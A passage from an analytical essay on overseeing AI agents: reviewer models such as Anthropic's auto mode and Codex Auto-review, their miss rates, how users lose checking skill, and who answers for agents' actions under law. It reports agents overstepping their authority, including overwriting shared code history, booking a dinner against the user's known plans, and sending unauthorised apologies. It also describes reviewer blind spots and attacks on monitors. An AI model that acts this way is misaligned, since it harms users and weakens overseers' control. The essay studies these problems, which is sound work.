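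These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags and can differ even when both modes produce the same number of harmful sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 sessions with serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the share would be 6.3 percent. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action itself looks suspicious, the share would be 2.4 percent.

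Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. The reviewing model allowed any harm that remains in an auto mode session. A grading model that tends to accept the same actions would miss much of that harm, while still counting the cruder mistakes that people approved by hand.

Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work. But its sessions probably ran longer and had more chances to go wrong, which would bias the comparison against it. I think the figures make it likely that auto mode does at least as well as prompts do with ordinary users, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the gap.

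Outside firms working with Anthropic have also attacked auto mode and found that it stops most or all of their attempts. However, an attack is a different problem from an agent that exceeds its authority while trying to do what the user asked.

### Mistakes that the agent and the reviewer share

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's actions is harmful, and the reviewing model misses 10 percent of harmful actions whatever their cause. Then one action in 1,000 does harm. Now suppose that a share *r* of the harmful actions come from a misunderstanding that the reviewing model has too, so that it allows all of them, and that it misses a share *m* of the rest. The share of harmful actions that get through is

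*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

If *r* is one half and *m* is 10 percent, this comes to 55 percent, and between five and six actions in 1,000 do harm. A test on invented cases might still show a miss rate of 10 percent, because those cases didn't come from anyone's misunderstanding.

There is some evidence that this happens. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user told an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. The agent had taken a general request as permission for a drastic step, and the reviewing model did the same. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewing model's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

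The table also fits this explanation. Auto mode missed 17 percent of the actions that a Claude agent had actually attempted and 5.7 percent of the invented leaks. The real cases might be harder to catch because one Claude model had already judged each action acceptable. But the two sets contain different kinds of harm, and there were only 52 real cases.

In March the reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that auto mode could supervise, so a model could be reviewing its own work. The two copies have different jobs and information, which makes this less circular than it sounds. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a boundary as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

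The two companies give the reviewer different information. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's explanations and whatever its tools returned, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision and hostile text on a web page never reaches the reviewer. When Anthropic included the omitted material, the reviewer did worse on the real cases. But without it, the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, only the omitted material would show where that name came from.

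Codex's reviewer does receive tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up facts. It can more easily catch an invented job name, but the agent's account may sway it. The published miss rates don't show which design is better, since each company used its own cases. A more useful test would give harmful actions that agents had proposed in real work to reviewing models from the agent's maker and from other companies. If the other companies' models caught many more, users would have a reason to buy the agent and the reviewer from different companies.

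### An email that is harmless in form

Suppose the owner of a small design studio tells her agent to chase unpaid invoices and lets it send reminders without asking her first. One client is three weeks late. On Monday he tells her by phone that his mother has died, and she decides to leave the invoice until next month. The agent then sends him a polite and accurate reminder.

A reviewing model would probably allow this email. The owner asked for reminders, the recipient is her client, and the message reveals no secrets. Claude Code's default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and interfering with shared systems. Codex's reviewer checks for much the same things. Under Sentinel, the permission to send reminders would cover this one, much as Robb's permission covered the messages that gave out his address.

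Even if the client had emailed instead of phoning, that might not have helped. The agent could have read the email, but a reviewer designed like Anthropic's wouldn't have received it. One designed like Codex's might have, but it is meant to stop serious or irreversible harm, and a badly timed reminder would hardly count.

Almost everybody objects to destructive acts such as wiping the wrong disk, so a company can write a rule against them, collect examples and count how many the model misses. Whether a reminder email is tactless depends on the client and the owner. A hired grader would see nothing wrong with a tactless one, and none of the miss rates in the table includes such emails.

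A reviewing model can therefore score very well and still miss actions that are unwelcome for reasons only the user knows. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 emails, of which five leak confidential data and 50 are unwelcome for such reasons. A model that blocks 89 percent of leaks would stop four or five of them. If it can't tell the unwelcome emails from harmless ones, it would block both at the same rate, which was 0.4 percent for auto mode, and most likely stop none of the 50.

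Priorities are even harder to review, because they concern how actions compare. An agent may spend a morning chasing a $40 invoice while the studio's best client waits for an answer. Each payment reminder it proposes is fine on its own, and the reviewer never sees a reply to the client because the agent hasn't proposed one.

A maker could instead train a model on a user's past letters to predict which drafts she would refuse to send. The model might catch a tone she never uses, but models did poorly at a similar task in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues. And if the news came by phone, training on her letters would not supply it.

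Claude Code and Codex also let users add their own rules. If an email product did the same, the owner could write "ask me before you write to anyone about money". The rule would work because it brings the email to the one person who knows about the phone call, and she could refuse it in a few seconds. But she has to think of the subject in advance, and emails about things other than money can also offend a client.

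### Who notices when the reviewer fails

A user soon notices when a reviewing model blocks too much, because her work stalls. If the model allows a harmful action, that action goes through like any other, and she learns of the mistake only from the damage.

OpenAI has a similar difficulty detecting wrong approvals. It monitors how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves, how much delay this adds, when users overrule it and which commands it keeps flagging. These measures are good at revealing needless refusals. For example, when a user overrules the reviewer, the refusal was probably wrong, but wrong approvals produce no equivalent signal. OpenAI also has people and AI systems attack the reviewer, and they have found commands that it approved but should have refused.

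Anthropic keeps a log of incidents among its own staff and studies flagged sessions from customers who allow it. Meta pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful attack that uses hidden instructions to hijack one user's agent, according to Sheasha. These efforts are likely to turn up attacks and spectacular accidents, but not mistakes like the reminder to the grieving client.

The user could inspect the reviews herself. Codex stores records of them on her computer, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before she changes her settings. This is a convenient way to find rules that cause too many requests, but a poor way to find misunderstandings that Codex and its reviewer share, because Codex is likely to miss them just as the reviewer did.

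Still, a reviewing model is much easier to test than a person, because its maker can show it thousands of dangerous actions without running any of them and repeat the test after every change. The model therefore gets some oversight from its maker, even though most users don't check it. But the tests cover only failures that someone has already imagined or discovered.

### One company's word, and what users stop doing

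Anthropic built the agent, the reviewing model, the pipeline that flagged the sessions and, apparently, the model that graded them. OpenAI also reports its own results. A company reporting on its own system makes many small decisions about what counts as harm, and it has a reason to make them in its own favour.

In their defence, both companies have published unflattering figures. Anthropic prominently reported its 17 percent miss rate, and OpenAI states that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. OpenAI has also published Auto-review's code and default policy, so outsiders can examine the rules, but they still can't examine the sessions, which would contain the evidence about ordinary mistakes. Letting an independent group draw its own sample of sessions and grade them with people or another company's model would answer most of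 this objection.

Another worry is that people will check even less once they know a model is checking, which would be ordinary automation complacency directed at two systems instead of one. According to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, wrote that his team uses auto mode exclusively and that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts". There is also more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that among the business customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more sets of code changes.

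The makers can answer that many users had already stopped reading prompts or switched them off. For someone who had no check, a reviewing model that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions is a large improvement. People who did read the prompts lose protection, mainly against mistakes that the model doesn't look for.

Suppose an agent would make 100 mistakes in a year, 40 of them destructive acts and 60 unwelcome emails. A user who reads every prompt stops 60 percent of the emails but only 20 percent of the destructive acts, because she finds the commands hard to follow. The reviewing model stops 85 percent of the destructive acts and none of the emails.

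| | Destructive acts stopped, of 40 | Unwelcome emails stopped, of 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user reads everything | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| The model reviews and the user stops reading | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| The model reviews the commands and the user reads the emails | 34 | 36 | 70 |

With these invented numbers, a reviewer that is four times better at catching destructive acts stops fewer mistakes overall if the user stops reading. But destructive acts are usually worse than unwelcome emails, and once one is about 1.4 times as bad, the second row beats the first. The third row beats both, however the two kinds of mistake are weighted, provided the user reads the emails as carefully as before.

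Programmers come closest to finding the second row good enough, since most of what their agents do is technical and they can test the result before anyone else depends on it. Users can't test an email to a client that way. Now that Anthropic is extending auto mode from Claude Code to most of its apps, a user who writes to clients through Claude should find out which of those apps will still show her an email before sending it.

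## Losing the skill needed to check

Seeing an email before it goes out helps a user only if she can tell what is wrong with it. If an agent has written to her clients for two years, she may have become worse at that. A new colleague who has never written to a client without an agent may not have learned it at all. Three different problems can leave someone unable to catch a mistake, or unlikely to:

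- **Skill loss** is a decline in a skill that someone once had. An accountant who built budgets for twenty years and then left them to an agent may no longer notice that a cost looks too low.
- **Failure to acquire** a skill affects people who never had it, such as a trainee who has only ever approved the agent's budgets.
- **Disuse** means that someone still has the skill but doesn't apply it. The accountant could find the error in ten minutes, but she doesn't look.

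The same error gets through in each case, but the remedies differ. A warning or some free time may be enough to get someone who still has the skill to use it again. Neither helps the trainee, who will look at the budget and not see the error. An accountant whose skill has faded may be the hardest to help, because she remembers being good at budgets and has little reason to doubt her judgement.

To tell whether people have lost a skill or just stopped using it, researchers have to take the AI away, give people a reason to try hard, and compare their results with what they could do before. The best-known evidence comes from medicine and meets only part of that standard.

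### Doctors working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

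The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 percent) in the three months after. This fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The doctors' workload also rose over the same period. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list, and the same doctors went from 795 examinations to 1,382. The study has no figures for how long they spent looking, so they may just have been in more of a hurry.

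With the AI on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such tools because the doctors working without AI had already become worse from using it. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered the later detection rates, both with and without AI.

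Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to not using a skill than to losing it.

A later Norwegian trial fits that reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent of examinations before, 39.5 percent during and 36.3 percent after, but there was no clear lasting gain after adjustment for differences between patients.

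The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think any loss may be temporary. Their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though, because the range around the result for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The AI also hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

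A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection either, although doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use, which could hide a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. Skill loss among experienced people is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is thin and conflicting.

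### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI chat assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

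The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

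Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write everything and averaged 39 percent. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65 percent. Two had it write the code, then asked it questions about that code, and averaged 86 percent. But these groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the ones who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with.

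The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin predicted that agents would do more harm, since they require even less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets.

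The agent's users built a better game in less time than the chatbot group but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started with.

This measures how well students understood one program, not their skill. Some questions tested whether they remembered which functions the code contained, and people naturally remember what they typed themselves. There was no clear gap on questions about how changing a line of code would affect the website, which are arguably the closest to what a reviewer has to work out.

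More worryingly, novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. An employer who looked only at the finished game couldn't have told the novices from the experts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because data on AI adoption mostly capture people using skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether anyone is forming new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

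The students in Balepur's study also stayed at the screen and gave the agent about six prompts each. None of these studies follows people who hand a whole job, such as managing their mail or accounts, to an agent for months.

### What office workers say

Outside medicine and programming, most of the evidence is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 usable examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people, who said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thought, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30 percent higher odds.

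The survey doesn't measure skill, and it can't show what caused what. Someone may check less because she trusts the AI, or trust it because it has been right about simple things. Many people also had a good reason not to think hard, such as a trivial task.

Their explanations still help separate two of the problems. Forty-four people said they lacked time to check, which is disuse. One sales representative said they had to meet a daily quota or risk losing their job, and had little time to think about what the AI produced. Fifty-eight people had trouble checking the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Skill loss is much harder to report, since people may not notice it.

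### The calculator objection

Few people still multiply large numbers by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. People can also judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner knows when the soup is too salty, and Maes could tell whether her mechanic had fixed the car. Perhaps overseeing an agent needs its own skills, such as knowing where to look and what to ask, and people can safely forget how to do the work themselves.

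A calculator reliably computes what is typed into it, so most remaining mistakes are the user's own, and she can catch many of them with a rough estimate. For example, 38 × 52 must be near 2,000, so an answer of 19,760 is wrong. People could give up long multiplication partly because they kept the simpler skill of estimating. How reassuring this example is for agents depends on which of their errors a user can catch without being able to do the work herself.

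| | She can catch | She may well miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The rent isn't the figure she agreed to. The notice period is 30 days on one page and 60 on another. | Nothing limits what she owes if something goes wrong. A standard phrase has a legal meaning she doesn't know. |
| Budget | The total doesn't match the rows. A cost differs from the invoice. | The budget spreads the insurance premium over twelve months, but it is due in January. A cost is missing altogether. |
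| Inbox | A reply is addressed to the wrong person or promises a date she can't make. | An important message never reached her. |

She can catch the errors in the middle column by comparing the work with something she already has or knows, and software could do some of this for her. She can catch most of those in the last column only if she already knows what a sound contract or budget contains. A checklist can supply part of that knowledge, since anyone can look for a limit on liability if it is on the list. But somebody who understood contracts had to write the list, and it covers only what that person thought of.

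The inbox is different because sorting mail takes no rare skill. The user instead loses knowledge of her own affairs, such as who is waiting for an answer and which client is annoyed. Bainbridge's plant operators lost similar knowledge of the plant when they stopped running it. The user can probably regain hers by reading her own mail for a few days.

So the objection is right about many errors, but not about omissions or unusual terms that look normal, which can be among the most expensive. It may still be right that people can learn to spot these errors without doing all the work by hand. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the manual work seems to teach little.

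Knowledge of the subject does seem to matter. Students with stronger coding skills understood their programs better in both of Balepur's groups, and the better programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found more hidden flaws. Both findings are correlations, however. A direct test would train one group to draft contracts and another only to review them, then give both the same flawed contract to review.

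### Keeping the skill

The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular work without AI as a remedy, but the Polish centres already had something similar. In the second period, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47 percent, with the AI switched off. If the AI caused the fall in detection, working without it almost half the time didn't prevent that fall. Practice may still preserve the ability itself, but it can't be relied on to restore people's attention once it has lapsed.

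Staying in practice need not take much time. Suppose a client letter takes 20 minutes to write and three to check. Writing ten letters takes 200 minutes, and checking ten written by the agent takes 30. If the user writes one herself and checks the other nine, she spends 47 minutes and keeps 90 percent of the time saved. Nobody has established whether writing one letter in ten is enough to maintain the skill.

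Another remedy is to have people form their own judgement before they see the system's. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which included making people wait for the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced people's tendency to accept wrong recommendations more than simple AI explanations did. The experiment tested decisions made on the spot, so it doesn't show that people keep their skills for longer. Budzyń and colleagues list cognitive forcing among the topics that future studies of doctors should examine.

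Agents make this harder, because the draft is usually ready when the user arrives. The interface could hide the draft until she writes a line about what the reply should say. If she writes "decline the discount, offer March" and the draft offers a discount, she will probably notice. Writing a line takes less time than writing the whole reply, though it won't help her catch a mistake she would have made herself.

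Trainees probably need more than a line, since they don't yet know what a good answer looks like. A law firm could have them draft a clause before they open the agent's version, then go through the differences with a senior colleague. They would then have their own errors to fix, which is how Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to debug. But the exercise takes two people's time, and a firm that bought the agent to save that time will be tempted to skip it.

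## Who answers for what an agent does

A firm that skips this exercise will still need someone to approve the agent's contracts, and the trainee's name will be on the ones that go wrong. Whether she should answer for them depends on what "answer for" means. One person can cause a harm, another can be to blame for it, a third can be legally liable and a fourth can have to put it right.

Benning's dinner in New York shows how they can diverge. Her Instinct agent booked it although it had information that she had other plans. In Mint's account, the restaurant waived its no-show fee of $50 a head. Suppose instead that she had noticed the booking too late and the restaurant had charged her $100 for an empty table for two.

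The agent caused that loss by making the booking. Benning also contributed by handing over her reservations, and so did Instinct by letting its agent book without asking. Blame is narrower than causation because it requires wrongdoing. Liability is a legal duty to pay, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for a driver's accident. Repair is the work of cancelling, apologising, refunding and preventing a repeat. In the real case, Benning had to arrange most of the repair and the restaurant gave up its fee, though neither seems to have been at fault.

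Software can cause a loss, but it has no money to cover it and no reputation among friends to damage. Siegler jokingly tells people to blame his AI agent for unanswered emails, but he is still responsible for them because he chose to stop checking his inbox.

### Whether clicking "allow" is enough for blame

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have known what she was doing, or have been at fault for not knowing, and she must have had control over it.

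A user who clicks "allow" has control if "deny" would have stopped the action. How much she knows depends on the prompt. Suppose Instinct had asked Benning, "Book a table for two on Thursday? You have other plans, and the restaurant charges $50 a head for not turning up." If she had approved that, she would have had both control and knowledge, and the $100 charge would be her own fault. If the prompt had instead been her fortieth of the day and read "Allow reservation?", she would have had control but little knowledge. She would have been somewhat careless not to open the details, but Instinct would share the blame, because a maker can find out how rarely people catch a bad request after dozens of harmless ones.

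A standing permission like Robb's is harder to judge. If Benning had clicked "always allow", she would have known that bookings would follow, but not that one would clash with her plans. She would be to blame only if she should have expected the clash, and most people would expect an agent that has their plans on record to avoid it.

Benning and Instinct also have access to different information. Benning knows what she is doing on Thursday, while Instinct can find out how often its agent double-books people. Only Instinct can add a check that runs before every booking.

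Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue, in a talk included in work by Langer and colleagues, that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions for the role. If they are right, a user whom nobody could fairly blame for approving an action was not an effective check on it. A maker that admits its users can't understand a prompt therefore can't count that prompt as a safeguard.

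### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people who operate automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares these operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, who thought a valve was shut when it was stuck open. But the light on their panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. An agent that reports "done" when it has only sent a request can mislead its user in much the same way.

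The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, takes up Elish's idea. Its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against adding a human to a decision to deflect accountability. It describes an operator with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Benning had the authority but presumably no training, and the agent had booked the table before she heard about it.

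If the restaurant's manager blamed her for the empty table, she would largely be a crumple zone. The manager sees her name on the booking and may never have heard of Instinct. Unlike a plant operator, though, she chose the agent for her own convenience and could have asked it only for suggestions. That is a fair reason for her to bear some of the cost, perhaps all $100, but it doesn't show that she was careless. A maker whose terms hold users responsible for everything an agent does, as Meta's do, blurs the difference between bearing the cost and being careless.

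### When nobody seems to be to blame

Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, had earlier raised the possibility that no one would be. Ordinarily the maker of a machine answers for its defects and the operator for how she uses it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither could predict or prevent. Neither then meets the conditions for blame, and the machine itself can't be blamed. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

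The dinner looks like an example only because neither Benning nor anyone at Instinct chose the restaurant. Instinct didn't need to predict this particular booking to guard against it. It only had to foresee that an agent would sometimes overlook a clash, and it could then have required approval for any reservation with a fee. Similarly, people blame a dog owner for leaving the gate open even if she couldn't predict whom her dog would bite.

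Matthias's argument is stronger when even the kind of failure is new. When a maker first gives an agent access to a phone's notifications, the maker may not foresee every way the agent will use them. After the first complaints, failing to foresee the problem is a much weaker defence. If nobody is to blame, the victim can still be compensated, because the law can make someone pay who wasn't at fault.

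### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what kind of control would prevent such gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep it but few could define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) proposes two conditions:

- **Tracking**: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
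- **Tracing**: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve the action. The dinner booking failed the tracking condition because Benning's other plans were a good reason not to book, and the agent had that information but booked anyway. An approval prompt would have given her a chance to catch the mistake, but it would not have made the agent more responsive to her reasons.

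Tracing may have succeeded. Someone at Instinct presumably decided which actions need an approval link. If that person understood that the agent could overlook a user's plans, she is answerable for the fee, even though she never saw the booking. But if everyone who knew about the weakness thought it was another team's problem, tracing failed as well.

The tracking condition is less clear about whose reasons count. Benning might want an agent to reserve tables at three restaurants so that she can choose one on the night. The agent would track her reasons perfectly but leave two restaurants with empty tables. Designers would have to decide how much weight to give the restaurants' interests, and the theory has no formula for this.

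### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such programs can form a contract under the Act even if no individual knew what they did or what the terms were. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. Benning set the agent to handle her reservations, so a court would probably attribute the booking to her, and she would probably owe the restaurant's fee if it had been clearly stated.

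The model law lets people undo some mistakes. A customer who orders 100 books instead of ten can cancel if the shop's software gave her no chance to correct the number, provided she acts promptly and returns the goods. But this rule covers errors people make when using someone else's software, and it doesn't obviously help a person whose own software made the error.

A human assistant who booked against instructions might have to repay her employer, but an electronic agent can't, so Benning would have to seek repayment from Instinct. That claim would depend heavily on Instinct's terms of service.

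In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the same website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had misled him through negligence and ordered it to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

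Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Anyone who uses software to deal with other people is answerable to them for what it tells them. The same reasoning would make Benning answerable to the restaurant, and it might make Instinct answerable to her if its agent had wrongly assured her that she could cancel the booking at no charge.

### Getting the money back

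Most purchase protection covers failures by the seller rather than mistakes by the agent. When PayPal announced in October 2025 that people would be able to pay with it inside ChatGPT, it said its buyer protection would apply. That protection refunds customers whose goods never arrive or differ from the description. A restaurant that held a table has delivered what it promised, even if the agent booked the table by mistake.

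Card rules do not fit the case much better. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual or apparent authority. A user who gave an agent her card for reservations has probably given it that authority, even if she objects to a particular reservation. The card rules would not cover Benning's bikini, because the agent bought it with store credit.

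Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, creates signed records of what a user requested and approved. These records could show whether an agent exceeded its authority, but they don't determine who pays for any resulting loss. An approval prompt before each purchase, such as Muse's, may prevent losses, but it doesn't compensate anyone for those that still occur.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose one booking in 200 clashes with plans the agent has on record, and each clash costs $100, for an average loss of 50 cents a booking. If Benning spends half a minute reading each request and values her time at $30 an hour, her check costs 25 cents a booking. If Instinct spends $50,000 on an automatic check and its agent makes a million bookings, that check costs 5 cents a booking. On these invented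 figures, Instinct should pay for the clashes, because it would then have a reason to build the cheaper check.

The result changes if Benning made her other plans by phone and never told the agent. Instinct's check would then find nothing, and only she could have prevented the loss. A sensible guarantee would refund losses when the agent ignored an instruction or information it already had, but not when the agent lacked a fact that only the user could supply.

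Putting things right can take an apology as well as money. Benning's agent handled her request to the restaurant, which is fine when the issue is a fee. But an apology is worth less when the person apologising doesn't know that anything happened. After the failed keyboard sale, Usman received an apology in Robb's name that Robb hadn't written.

### Whether a user's permission opens the door

An agent may also need permission from the owner of the site it visits. Amazon has been suing the AI company Perplexity over this since November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that shops for its user. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions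 for navigating the site.

Amazon won the first ruling in March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*. In that case, the court found that a company had broken the law by continuing to enter Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

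The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ban during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person". On their reading, the user accessed Amazon through her own browser, and Perplexity did not access it. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

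The judges decided that Perplexity never entered, so they did not rule on whether the user's permission is enough. They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as entering, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them instead. Protecting the agent's maker could therefore shift legal liability to the user.

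The reasoning may not protect makers of personal agents either. Comet runs on the user's computer, but Muse and its rivals browse from cloud computers their makers provide, so a judge could find it much harder to say that only the user's browser communicated with the shop.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set the terms on which agents may enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's earlier view that a ban "would impair consumer choice". Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that later that month Amazon blocked Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals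 court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). So as of December 2026, no final judgment has settled whether a user's permission is enough, and a site can still try to block agents by technical means.

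### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act tries to secure human oversight before something goes wrong, whereas courts mostly assign responsibility afterwards. Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

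Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer whose talk Langer and colleagues also summarise, points out that the Act puts no such duty on private end-users.

Most personal agents fall outside these rules, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, not tasks like booking dinner. An agent that ranked job applicants for an employer would be covered. However, the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and Lauber-Rönsberg asks how far that exemption reaches. This matters because an agent that only gathers documents for a manager can still leave out one that would have changed her mind.

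Even the high-risk duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 rightly mentions automation bias, but people who know about a bias often show it anyway. The article also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider could supply a warning, a clear display and a stop button without ever testing whether overseers press the button, for instance by deliberately inserting a bad output.

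The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, would not help Benning either. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as a no-show fee.

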